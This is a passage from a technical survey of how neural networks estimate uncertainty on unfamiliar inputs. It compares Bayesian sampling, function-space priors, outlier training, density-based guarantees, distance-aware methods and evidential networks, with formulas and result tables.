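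Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the Bayesian network but barely affected the ordinary one. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the effect of the same kind of noise depended on whether the training data had determined the weights.

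On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC network from the earlier study was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although the HMC network had been over 5 points more accurate on clean images. On digits with added fog or brightness, one convolutional Bayesian network was no better than guessing, while an ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

This also explains why ensembles can be more robust than the exact posterior. Ordinary training teaches each member to ignore directions that never varied in the training data. A closer approximation to the posterior restores the random weights along those directions. Under this prior, the exact posterior correctly represents the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, but the prior treats a black corner pixel as just as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit.

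The same mechanism could make Bayesian networks fragile when the training set is small, because more directions are then constant by chance. Izmailov and colleagues found cases where HMC did worse than ordinary training for this reason. Raina and Schmah's better results with small training sets were for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is a different task.

### Priors that ignore unseen directions

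Izmailov and colleagues' remedy is a prior called EmpCov, which gives the first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the prior is

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance $s^2$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha s^2 + \epsilon$. A constant direction gets only $\epsilon$, so the sampled networks nearly ignore it.

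EmpCov made the Bayesian networks more robust, especially to noise, and brought them roughly level with ensembles. But networks with this prior still did worse than ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the prior alone helped little for a convolutional network on MNIST. Changing the temperature of the posterior was less effective. A "cold" posterior is the usual density raised to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1, which concentrates it on the most probable weights. At $T = 0.01$, this improved performance on some kinds of noise but worsened it on other corruptions.

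*Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (Wang and Aitchison, 2022) introduced ShiftMatch, a method that reuses the existing HMC samples. It transforms the features of a batch of corrupted test images at every layer so that their means and spatial correlations match those of the training images. At the strongest level of corruption, ShiftMatch improved the HMC networks' performance by 24.6% and that of ensembles by 12.4%. The HMC networks with ShiftMatch clearly outperformed plain ensembles, though the plain ensembles had no access to the batch of corrupted images. Because ShiftMatch needs such a batch, it is unsuitable for a single unfamiliar image.

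EmpCov helps because it treats directions in which the training inputs don't vary as irrelevant. This is usually sensible for image noise, but it could be wrong for a hospital measurement that happened to be constant among the training patients. A network that ignored that measurement would stay confident about a patient with an extreme value. Wang and Aitchison point out that the older Zellner g-prior does the opposite and increases the variance in directions where the inputs vary little. We can't tell from the training data which assumption is right, because the relevant inputs are missing.

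### Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee uncertainty

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue more generally that we shouldn't expect Bayesian inference to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the model allows only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, whose predictions differ on every input. Once the training data show that $g$ is right, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even for inputs far from those data.

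For example, let $g$ give the label "dog" a probability of 0.8 for every input, and let $h$ give it 0.2. Both start with a prior probability of one half. After ten training examples, eight of them dogs, the data favour $g$ by a factor of $4^{8-2} = 4{,}096$, and the posterior probability of $h$ is 0.02%. The Bayesian classifier therefore puts almost all its probability on $g$ for aeroplanes and random static too. This follows correctly from its prior, which ruled out any hypothesis that agrees with $g$ on animals and differs elsewhere.

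Real networks can represent far more than two functions, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that this flexibility isn't enough to make the functions that fit the data disagree elsewhere. The amount of disagreement depends on how much prior probability each function gets, which depends on the architecture and the prior over the weights.

The opposite can also happen. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, imagines that all the training inputs are at $x = 0$, where the labels are fair coin flips, while every label at $x = 1$ equals a hidden bit. Examples at $x = 0$ carry no information about the bit, so however many there are, the epistemic uncertainty at $x = 1$ stays at its maximum of 0.69. A single label from $x = 1$ would remove it. Whether more data reduce epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on where the data come from. The two examples show that the same rule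 of inference can leave all the uncertainty about unseen inputs in place or remove nearly all of it.

### Which priors make uncertainty follow the data?

In a Gaussian process, exact inference is possible for regression, so a poor approximation cannot be the cause of any failure. The prior is a kernel $k(x, x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After $n$ training examples, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is

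$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i),$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the training inputs and on $x_*$. The first term is the prior uncertainty, and the sum is the reduction due to the data.

With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 / 2\ell^2}$, the prior uncertainty is the same everywhere, and a training point reduces it only within a few multiples of the length scale $\ell$. The total reduction at an input resembles a kernel density estimate, which measures how common an input is by adding up bumps centred on the training points. Uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, so it is high where those data are sparse, as a detector requires. D'Angelo and Henning warn that this resemblance probably breaks down in high dimensions, so it offers little assurance for images.

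A very wide neural network corresponds to a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. For one hidden layer of ReLUs, a single input, no offsets and suitably scaled weights, the kernel is $xx'$ if $x$ and $x'$ have the same sign and zero otherwise. The table compares the standard deviations after one training example at $x = 1$, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and $\ell = 1$.

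| $x_*$ | RBF kernel | ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 (training point) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Uncertainty is lowest at the training point with the RBF kernel, but at the zero input with the ReLU kernel. There is no training data at zero, but a ReLU network without offsets always outputs zero there. With random offsets, that output would no longer be exactly zero, but the prior uncertainty would still vary across inputs, and the kernel would still not depend only on the distance between inputs.

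D'Angelo and Henning found the same difference in two dimensions, using training data from two clusters. Uncertainty followed the clusters closely with the RBF kernel, but much less closely with the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network. They then used HMC to sample networks of ordinary width, and even at moderate widths the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinitely wide networks. Networks with cosine activations behaved like the RBF kernel, so architecture can supply a suitable prior. The weight prior also mattered. With two different weight priors, the same network fitted a one-dimensional dataset well but gave very different uncertainty away from the data.

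They also trained an exact model of an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 images per pair. They deliberately compared the most uncertain test digit with the least uncertain clothing image, and the digit had much higher uncertainty. This shows that exact inference can rank individual images wrongly, but not how often, because they chose the two extremes. In an earlier workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe acknowledged that the computation required had restricted their experiments to low-dimensional problems.

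### When a better prior lowers uncertainty

Prior knowledge can improve predictions while making unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a periodic function with two Gaussian processes, one with an RBF kernel and one with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had a lower mean squared test error (0.014, compared with 0.029) and gave the training data a higher probability. But its uncertainty did not rise outside the range of the training data, because a few observed cycles determine all the others.

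If the function really is periodic, low uncertainty far from the training data is correct, because the model can predict well there even though the inputs are unfamiliar. The trade-off is therefore between predicting well beyond the data and recognising that an input lies beyond them. EmpCov involves the same trade-off, as it improves predictions on noisy images by making the network less sensitive to the directions in which those images are unusual.

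### Choosing a prior over functions

The obvious response is to choose a prior over functions directly instead of over weights. The *laplax* software includes one such method, FSP-Laplace, which combines a Gaussian process prior with a Laplace approximation. *laplax* argues that it is virtually impossible to formulate a good prior for weights because they have no interpretable meaning. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) instead learns the network's activation functions, and found that even one wide hidden layer could then match a chosen prior over functions.

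D'Angelo and Henning point out that many methods of this kind require someone to choose a set of inputs on which the network should match the desired prior, and that the match may fail outside that set. In one of their examples, a network followed its target Gaussian process inside the chosen range but not beyond it. Covering every kind of unfamiliar image in advance is hardly possible, and they compare trying to do so to training on examples of unfamiliar data.

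*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) places the prior on the unknown distribution of the data. It then samples plausible distributions and fits a network to each. Where there are few or no observations, the uncertainty depends on a base distribution that the user supplies. This makes the assumption explicit, but the user still has to decide what could plausibly happen in those regions.

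Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, avoid fixing the set of inputs in advance by letting the prior depend on the test input $x_*$. They note that in a standard Bayesian network, the posterior over the weights is the same whatever the test input is. Their conclusion that a new input does not affect predictive uncertainty is too strong, because the same set of networks can agree about one input and disagree about another, and the RBF kernel relies on this.

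For a classifier, their prior gives higher probability to weights that make $\sum_y \log p(y \mid x, w)$ high at the training inputs and at $x_*$. With two classes, this sum is −1.39 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but −4.62 for 0.99 and 0.01, so the prior favours uncertain predictions. The training labels can outweigh this effect at the training inputs, but $x_*$ has no label. To learn how uncertainty should change under a shift, the method trains on many small random subsets of the training data, whose inputs differ somewhat from the full set. Slavutsky and Blei report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods under covariate shift. However, these subsets cannot contain an entirely new kind of input, so the method can learn less from them about unknown classes.

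### The case for more sampling

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should put more effort into sampling and less into refining Gaussian approximations. They say that sampling used to take 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training, but now takes about the same time if each chain starts from a trained network. They also defend simple Gaussian priors on the weights, citing recent Bayesian networks that perform very well with them. The table gives some of the results they collected. Log-probability is the average log-probability of the correct answer, where higher is better.

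| Model and task | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Log-probability | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet subset | Log-probability | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 language model, fine-tuned | AUROC on unfamiliar text | 0.80 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0.95 |

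The first three rows concern familiar images, where HMC had already done well in 2021. None of the four rows covers corrupted images, where HMC failed. The Llama result is the most relevant to unknown inputs, and the gain is large, but the comparison is with a single fine-tuned model, not an ensemble. Sampling also raised that model's loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40.

Chains that start from trained networks may avoid some of HMC's trouble with corrupted inputs, because the starting weights are already small in directions in which the training data never varied. But as the chains ran longer and explored the posterior better, those weights would gradually become random again, unless the prior changed too.

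*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) supports the emphasis on inference, at least for familiar images. The experiments combined several approximate methods with four simple weight priors and a wide range of posterior temperatures. The choice of prior made little difference, and the method and temperature mattered much more. Methods that train several networks and push them apart did best, and mean-field methods did worst even at their best temperatures.

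Cooling the posterior helped the mean-field methods a lot. In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues had attributed the benefit of cold posteriors largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Cheng and colleagues used no augmentation, so for mean-field methods the poor approximation is a more likely cause. Their four priors all treat the weights as independent and contain no information about which inputs are unfamiliar. The experiments therefore do not contradict D'Angelo and Henning, and Cheng and colleagues say that function-space priors could have different effects.

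*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested regression in regions missing from the training data. HMC with ReLU networks was the most robust in accuracy but took the most computation. A mean-field method outperformed all the others as the networks became wider.

Prediction may remain computationally demanding even if sampling becomes efficient, because every sampled network has to process each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times the computing resources of using one network, even when the work runs in parallel. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set after training, and regard this as one of the main problems still to solve.

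## Can a network be trained or built to be unsure far from its data?

Training on outliers can make a network unsure about similar inputs, and some changes to its output guarantee low confidence on inputs far enough from the training data. None of the methods below guarantees low confidence on an unknown class whose images resemble the training images. Their main practical advantage is that they require only one pass through one network per input, whereas a sampled posterior requires many.

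### Training on outliers

In ordinary training, every example belongs to a known class, so the loss contains no term for inputs from outside. CEDA, ACET and outlier exposure add one. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[L_{\text{out}}(z)\big],$$

where the first part is the usual training loss, $z$ is an outlier and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on outliers.

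Hein and colleagues proposed CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), whose penalty is the logarithm of the confidence:

$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = \log \max_k p_k(z).$$

The outliers are noise. Half of them are training images with shuffled pixels and half are uniform noise, all blurred and then stretched to full contrast. At about the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure, which uses a large collection of real images instead. Its penalty is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and uniform probabilities:

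$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z).$$

Both penalties are lowest when all $K$ classes get the same probability, but their gradients differ when the network is very confident. Suppose a ten-class network has a confidence of 0.99 on an outlier. The gradient with respect to the top logit is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ for CEDA's penalty and $0.99 - 0.1 = 0.89$ for outlier exposure's.

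CEDA lowers confidence on the noise images it samples, but there may still be very similar images on which confidence is high. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) searches for them. It starts from a noise image $z$ and changes each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 40 small steps that raise the network's confidence. It then applies the penalty to the result:

$$L_{\text{out}}(z) = \max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \leq 0.3} \; \log \max_k p_k(u).$$

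The table shows the mean confidence of Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. For altered noise, they ran the same kind of search with 200 steps.

| Test images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Altered noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

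Training on noise also helped with house numbers, where ACET raised the AUROC from 85.0% to 98.1%. ACET made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 or on photographs of classrooms. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are structured like the training images. ACET did not reduce accuracy, as the test error was 8.9% for the plain network and 8.4% with ACET.

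Networks trained with ACET still reached 99.9% confidence on uniform noise multiplied by a large enough number, as expected from the ReLU theorem. ACET raised the median multiplier needed to reach that confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

Outlier exposure does much better on images that resemble the training data. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) compared it with other methods, using a collection of 80 million tiny images as the outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC from 87.3% to 95.3%. The test somewhat favours outlier exposure, because both CIFAR datasets came from that same collection. A user who cannot predict which unfamiliar images the network will encounter may have no outlier images that resemble them so closely.

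Outlier exposure has mixed effects under covariate shift. Rashid and colleagues found that it gave some of the lowest calibration errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it has reduced accuracy under such shifts in other experiments.

### Guaranteeing low confidence with a density model

Meinke and Hein wanted a guarantee that does not depend on which outliers a network meets in training. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), combines an ordinary classifier with two density models. One model, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, estimates how common an input is among familiar images, and the other, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, how common it is among outliers. If $s_k(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, the final probability is

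$$p_k(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\, s_k(x) + \rho\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \rho\, p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, which they set to 1.

This is a weighted average of the softmax prediction and a uniform one. Suppose softmax gives one of ten classes a probability of almost 1. If the input is nine times as likely under the familiar density as under the outlier density, the final confidence is 91%. If the two densities are equal, it is 55%. If the familiar density is a hundredth of the outlier density, it is 11%. The order of the classes never changes, because the uniform part adds the same amount to each.

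Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and every Gaussian in the outlier mixture is wider than every Gaussian in the familiar one. Far from all the centres, the narrower Gaussians therefore fall towards zero much faster, and the uniform prediction takes over. Consider one Gaussian of each kind with the same centre, the familiar one with width $\sigma$ and the outlier one with width $\theta > \sigma$. At distance $D$ from the centre, the ratio of the densities is

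$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{out}}} = \left(\frac{\theta}{\sigma}\right)^{d} \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{\theta^2}\right)\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The ratio tends to zero, so confidence tends to $1/K$ however large the logits become. Meinke and Hein prove the same limit for any number of Gaussians, with an explicit distance beyond which confidence is at most $(1+\epsilon)/K$.

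In this simple case, the distance can be quite short. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and a random point from the familiar Gaussian typically lies about $55\sigma$ from its centre. With $\theta = 2\sigma$ and ten classes, confidence is at most 10.1% beyond about $75\sigma$. Real images do not follow one Gaussian, so this example only illustrates how sharply the densities can separate in high dimensions.

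The method can also limit confidence over a whole region. Any image within a distance $R$ of a given image is at most $R$ closer to each familiar centre, and at most $R$ farther from each outlier centre, than the given image is. Putting these worst cases into the density ratio gives an upper bound on confidence throughout the region.

Meinke and Hein used these regions to test other methods. Around each of 200 noise images, they found the largest region in which CCU's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times the uniform value. They then searched each region for the image on which each method was most confident. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks, including evidential networks, which are explained later in this section. The last three columns are AUROC.

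| Method | Test error | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.6% | 95.8% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Evidential network | 7.0% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 6.1% | 93.7% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 98.8% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| CCU | 5.8% | 98.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

An AUROC of 0.0% means practically every altered noise image got a higher confidence than every real photograph. Outlier exposure failed this way even though its AUROC on ordinary uniform noise was 98.8%. The test suits CCU, because CCU's own guarantee defined the regions. But Meinke and Hein checked that the regions contained no training or test images, so low confidence was correct throughout.

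On real photographs, CCU was slightly worse than outlier exposure, which has no density model. Most of CCU's ability to detect realistic images therefore seems to come from training on outliers, while the guarantee comes from the density model. ACET used the same tiny images as starting points here, but it did not improve on the plain network for CIFAR-100.

The density model also limits how useful the guarantee is. Meinke and Hein chose Gaussian mixtures because their behaviour far from the data is easy to control, which is not true of more powerful generative models. But distance from a few hundred centres is a crude way to recognise an unknown class. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, CCU's AUROC was 80.2%, compared with 78.6% for the plain network.

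### An extra class that wins far away

Rashid and colleagues obtain a guarantee without a density model. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. If $h_1, \dots, h_m$ are the features entering the last layer, the logit of the extra class is

$$z_{K+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j h_j^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0.$$

The ordinary logits are linear in the features, while the extra logit is quadratic with only positive weights. If the features grow without limit, the extra logit eventually exceeds all the others. If the features stay bounded, so do all the logits. In both cases, the probability of a known class cannot tend to 1, whatever network supplies the features.

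Rashid and colleagues prove a stronger result for ReLU networks, under a condition similar to the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Along almost any ray, the probability of the extra class tends to 1. This is because, in the last affine region the ray enters, the known classes' logits grow at most in proportion to the distance multiplier $\alpha$, while the extra logit grows in proportion to $\alpha^2$. The argument holds only if at least one feature keeps growing. If every ReLU in the last hidden layer is off, the features are constant and the extra class may never have the highest probability.

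The theorem does not determine where the extra class overtakes the others. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the "dog" logit was $0.5x$ higher than the "cat" logit, and the training data lay between −3 and 3. If the "cat" logit is zero and the extra class has a logit of $0.1x^2 - 5$, the extra class hardly affects the predictions on the training data and overtakes "dog" at $x = 10$. With a logit of $0.01x^2 - 5$, it overtakes "dog" only at about $x = 58$, and at $x = 40$ the confidence in "dog" is still 99.99%.

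PreLoad trains the extra class on auxiliary images to bring the change closer to the data. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 such images and compared PreLoad with an ordinary extra class, whose logit is linear in the features. The table shows FPR95, where lower is better. The first two numerical columns are averages over six sets of unfamiliar images, two of which are noise. The last column is for uniform noise multiplied by 10,000.

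| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 51.1% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian mixture on the features | 38.0% | 66.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 11.7% | 60.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary extra class | 5.7% | 27.5% | 20% |
| PreLoad | 6.0% | 25.9% | 0% |

The squared features made PreLoad reliable on scaled noise, but they were not why it detected realistic images well, since the ordinary extra class did about as well on those. On scaled noise, the ordinary extra class accepted a mean of 20% of the inputs over five runs, with a standard error of 20 points, which is what one would see if one run accepted all the noise and the other four rejected all of it.

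A network with an extra class can also assign that class to inputs that still have a correct label. For example, a corrupted photograph of a dog may look more like the auxiliary images than like the clean training photographs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, calibration worsened more with the ordinary extra class than with most other methods. PreLoad did better when Rashid and colleagues added it to a trained network and fine-tuned for ten epochs.

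### Keeping distant inputs distant

Distance-aware methods estimate uncertainty from how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and they do not need outliers in training. Two well-known examples are the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU).

SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. With the exact kernel, each logit returns to its prior distribution far from the training features, so the class probabilities become uniform. SNGP approximates the kernel with a finite number of random cosine features, so this holds only approximately.

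DDU keeps the ordinary softmax layer and fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class. The combined density of these Gaussians measures how familiar an input is, while the softmax probabilities still measure ambiguity between the known classes.

Both methods fail when the features of unfamiliar and known images overlap, a problem researchers often call feature collapse. Ordinary training does not push a network to preserve details that never help to separate its classes.

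Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent such collapse. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The method scales down a layer's weights whenever this norm exceeds a chosen limit. This only stops distances from growing too much, so the method relies on skip connections to stop them from shrinking to zero.

A block with a skip connection turns its input $h$ into $h + g(h)$. Suppose the limits on the weights ensure that $g$ stretches the distance between any two inputs by a factor of at most $c$, with $c < 1$. The block moves two inputs $h$ and $h'$ towards each other by at most $c\lVert h - h' \rVert$, so

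$$(1-c)\lVert h - h' \rVert \;\leq\; \lVert (h + g(h)) - (h' + g(h')) \rVert \;\leq\; (1+c)\lVert h - h' \rVert.$$

Different inputs to the block therefore always have different outputs.

For a whole network, this guarantee is weak. After ten blocks with $c = 0.5$, the distance between two inputs may have shrunk to a thousandth of its original value or grown 58-fold. One image can start ten times as far from a known image as a second image does and still end up closer to it. If $c$ is 1 or more, the lower bound disappears.

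Image classifiers also reduce the number of dimensions. ResNet-18 passes only 512 features to its last layer. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and any continuous function from 3,072 numbers to 512 must give some different images the same features, whatever the limits on the weights.

Even perfectly preserved distances might not help, because the inequality concerns distances between pixel values. Two photographs of dogs against different backgrounds can differ in more pixels than photographs of a dog and a wolf against the same background. A good classifier has to represent the two dogs similarly, and spectral normalisation does not determine which other images end up with similar representations.

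Rashid and colleagues use the name DDU for the Gaussian mixture in the table above, which they fitted to the features of a network trained without spectral normalisation. It rejected all the scaled noise on all five datasets. This makes sense, because the features of a ReLU network usually grow as the input moves outward along a ray, which takes them far from the Gaussians. Detecting such inputs therefore does not require spectral normalisation.

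On realistic images, the mixture lowered FPR95 from 51.1% to 38.0% for CIFAR-10 but raised it from 10.9% to 47.7% for handwritten digits. Spectral normalisation would have to help with these images, and the experiment does not show whether it does. The inequality alone gives little reason to expect a reliable benefit.

### Evidential networks

Softmax gives one set of class probabilities and doesn't indicate how well supported they are. An evidential network instead outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. A narrow distribution means the class probabilities are well supported, and a wide one means they could easily be different.

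Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace softmax with a ReLU, so that the network's outputs are non-negative amounts of evidence $e_1, \dots, e_K$. The Dirichlet distribution has parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. With $S = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K$, the expected class probabilities and the uncertainty $u$ are

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

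With no evidence, the probabilities are uniform and $u = 1$. If one of ten classes has evidence of 40 and the others have none, then $S = 50$, the top class has a probability of 0.82 and $u = 0.2$.

These outputs depend on the size of the logits as well as on the differences between them. Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Unknowns*, illustrate this with the logits 0, 5, 0, 0 and −5, 0, −5, −5. Softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.98 in both cases. If the evidence is the exponential of the logit, the evidential probabilities are 0.96 and 0.40. (Zong and colleagues print other values, but these follow from their formula.)

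For an example whose correct class is $y$, Sensoy and colleagues' loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}\right] + \lambda_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The sum is the expected squared error, made up of the error of the average prediction and the variance around it. The last term penalises evidence for wrong classes. In $\tilde{\alpha}$, the parameter of the correct class is set back to 1, so correct evidence goes unpenalised. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs to prevent the network from settling on uniform predictions too early.

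This loss has no term for inputs far from the training data. In a ReLU network, the evidence for a class along a ray is eventually $\max(0, \alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k)$, where $\alpha$ is the distance multiplier from the earlier theorem. If the slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ is positive for any class, the total evidence grows without limit and $u$ tends to zero, though no class probability has to approach 1. For example, if two classes have slopes of 3 and 1 and the rest have negative slopes, the probabilities of those two classes approach 75% and 25%, but the network reports almost no uncertainty about them.

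### Does the evidence measure epistemic uncertainty?

In Bayesian statistics, a Dirichlet distribution can be updated by counting labels. If all $K$ parameters start at 1, each label observed for the same kind of input adds 1 to the parameter of its class, so after 100 labels the parameters sum to $S = K + 100$. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink in this way as data accumulate. An evidential network's evidence looks like such a count, but the network learns it by minimising a loss.

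Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several common evidential losses teach a network in the limit of unlimited data and flexibility. One such loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))}\big[-\log \pi_y\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x)) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big),$$

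where $\pi$ is a set of class probabilities. For a single example, minimising this loss is the same as matching the Bayesian posterior after seeing its label $1/\lambda$ times. Over many examples, the loss averages these targets instead of adding up the observations. If $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for input $x$, the best parameters are

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

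The ideal network's uncertainty on familiar inputs does not depend on the number of training examples. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, it has $u = 0.5$ on every familiar input, whether it learned from a thousand examples or a million. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it has $u = 0.09$. The reported uncertainty is therefore an artefact of a setting the user chooses. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though test accuracy rose.

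The exact formula does not cover Sensoy and colleagues' original loss, which uses squared error and leaves evidence for the correct class out of the penalty. But that loss does not tie evidence to the number of examples either. When an input's label is certain, more evidence for the correct class always lowers the loss, so the evidence can keep growing as long as training continues.

Other critics reached similar conclusions with different arguments. According to Shen and colleagues, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) argues that the learned uncertainty is inconsistent with a reference distribution. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites earlier proofs that the best Dirichlet distribution collapses to a single point, but Shen and colleagues report an error in proofs from that line of work. The distribution does collapse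 without the KL term in the loss above, because any spread around the true probabilities then raises the expected loss. With the KL term, $\lambda$ determines the spread.

Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks sometimes detect unfamiliar inputs well because they resemble detectors based on energy, a score computed from the overall size of the logits. Training raises $S$ on familiar inputs, and if $S$ stays lower on unfamiliar ones, it separates the two. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a smaller $\lambda$ always improved detection, as expected if the method works by making $S$ very large on familiar inputs.

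To fix this, they bring back uncertainty about the weights by training many networks on random subsets of the data, then training a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. The evidential network's uncertainty shrank with more data, and it was among the best evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar images, especially when trained on CIFAR-100. This requires training all the other networks first, but each new input still needs only one pass.

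### Replies and recent tests

The most direct reply concedes the main point. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, accept that evidential uncertainty does not vanish with more data and argue that it measures something else. They distinguish uncertainty about the weights from distributional uncertainty, which is the spread of the Dirichlet distribution once the weights are fixed. For large $S$, a standard measure of that spread is approximately

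$$\frac{K-1}{2S},$$

which is proportional to $u = K/S$ when $K$ is fixed.

This interpretation is consistent, but it does not show that $S$ falls when it should. Liu and colleagues found that $u$ closely tracked two other measures of distributional uncertainty on corrupted images, while disagreement within an ensemble followed a different pattern. All three distributional measures depend strongly on the same $S$, so they agree almost automatically.

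Their revised method changes the prior and the weight of the KL term during training. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of detection, was 92.6% with $u$ as the score, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier evidential method. Against CIFAR-100, it was 85.4%, compared with 87.7%. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 6 points. The comparison did not include an ordinary softmax network, so it cannot show whether evidential outputs improve on plain confidence.

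*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* repeats a more modest defence of evidential learning, that it is a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. It adds that stopping training early and rewarding spread-out distributions can prevent collapse. This defence is reasonable if tests show that the heuristic works for the task at hand. In Meinke and Hein's comparison, though, the evidential CIFAR-10 network was no better than a plain one at detecting CIFAR-100 images and was worse at detecting house numbers.

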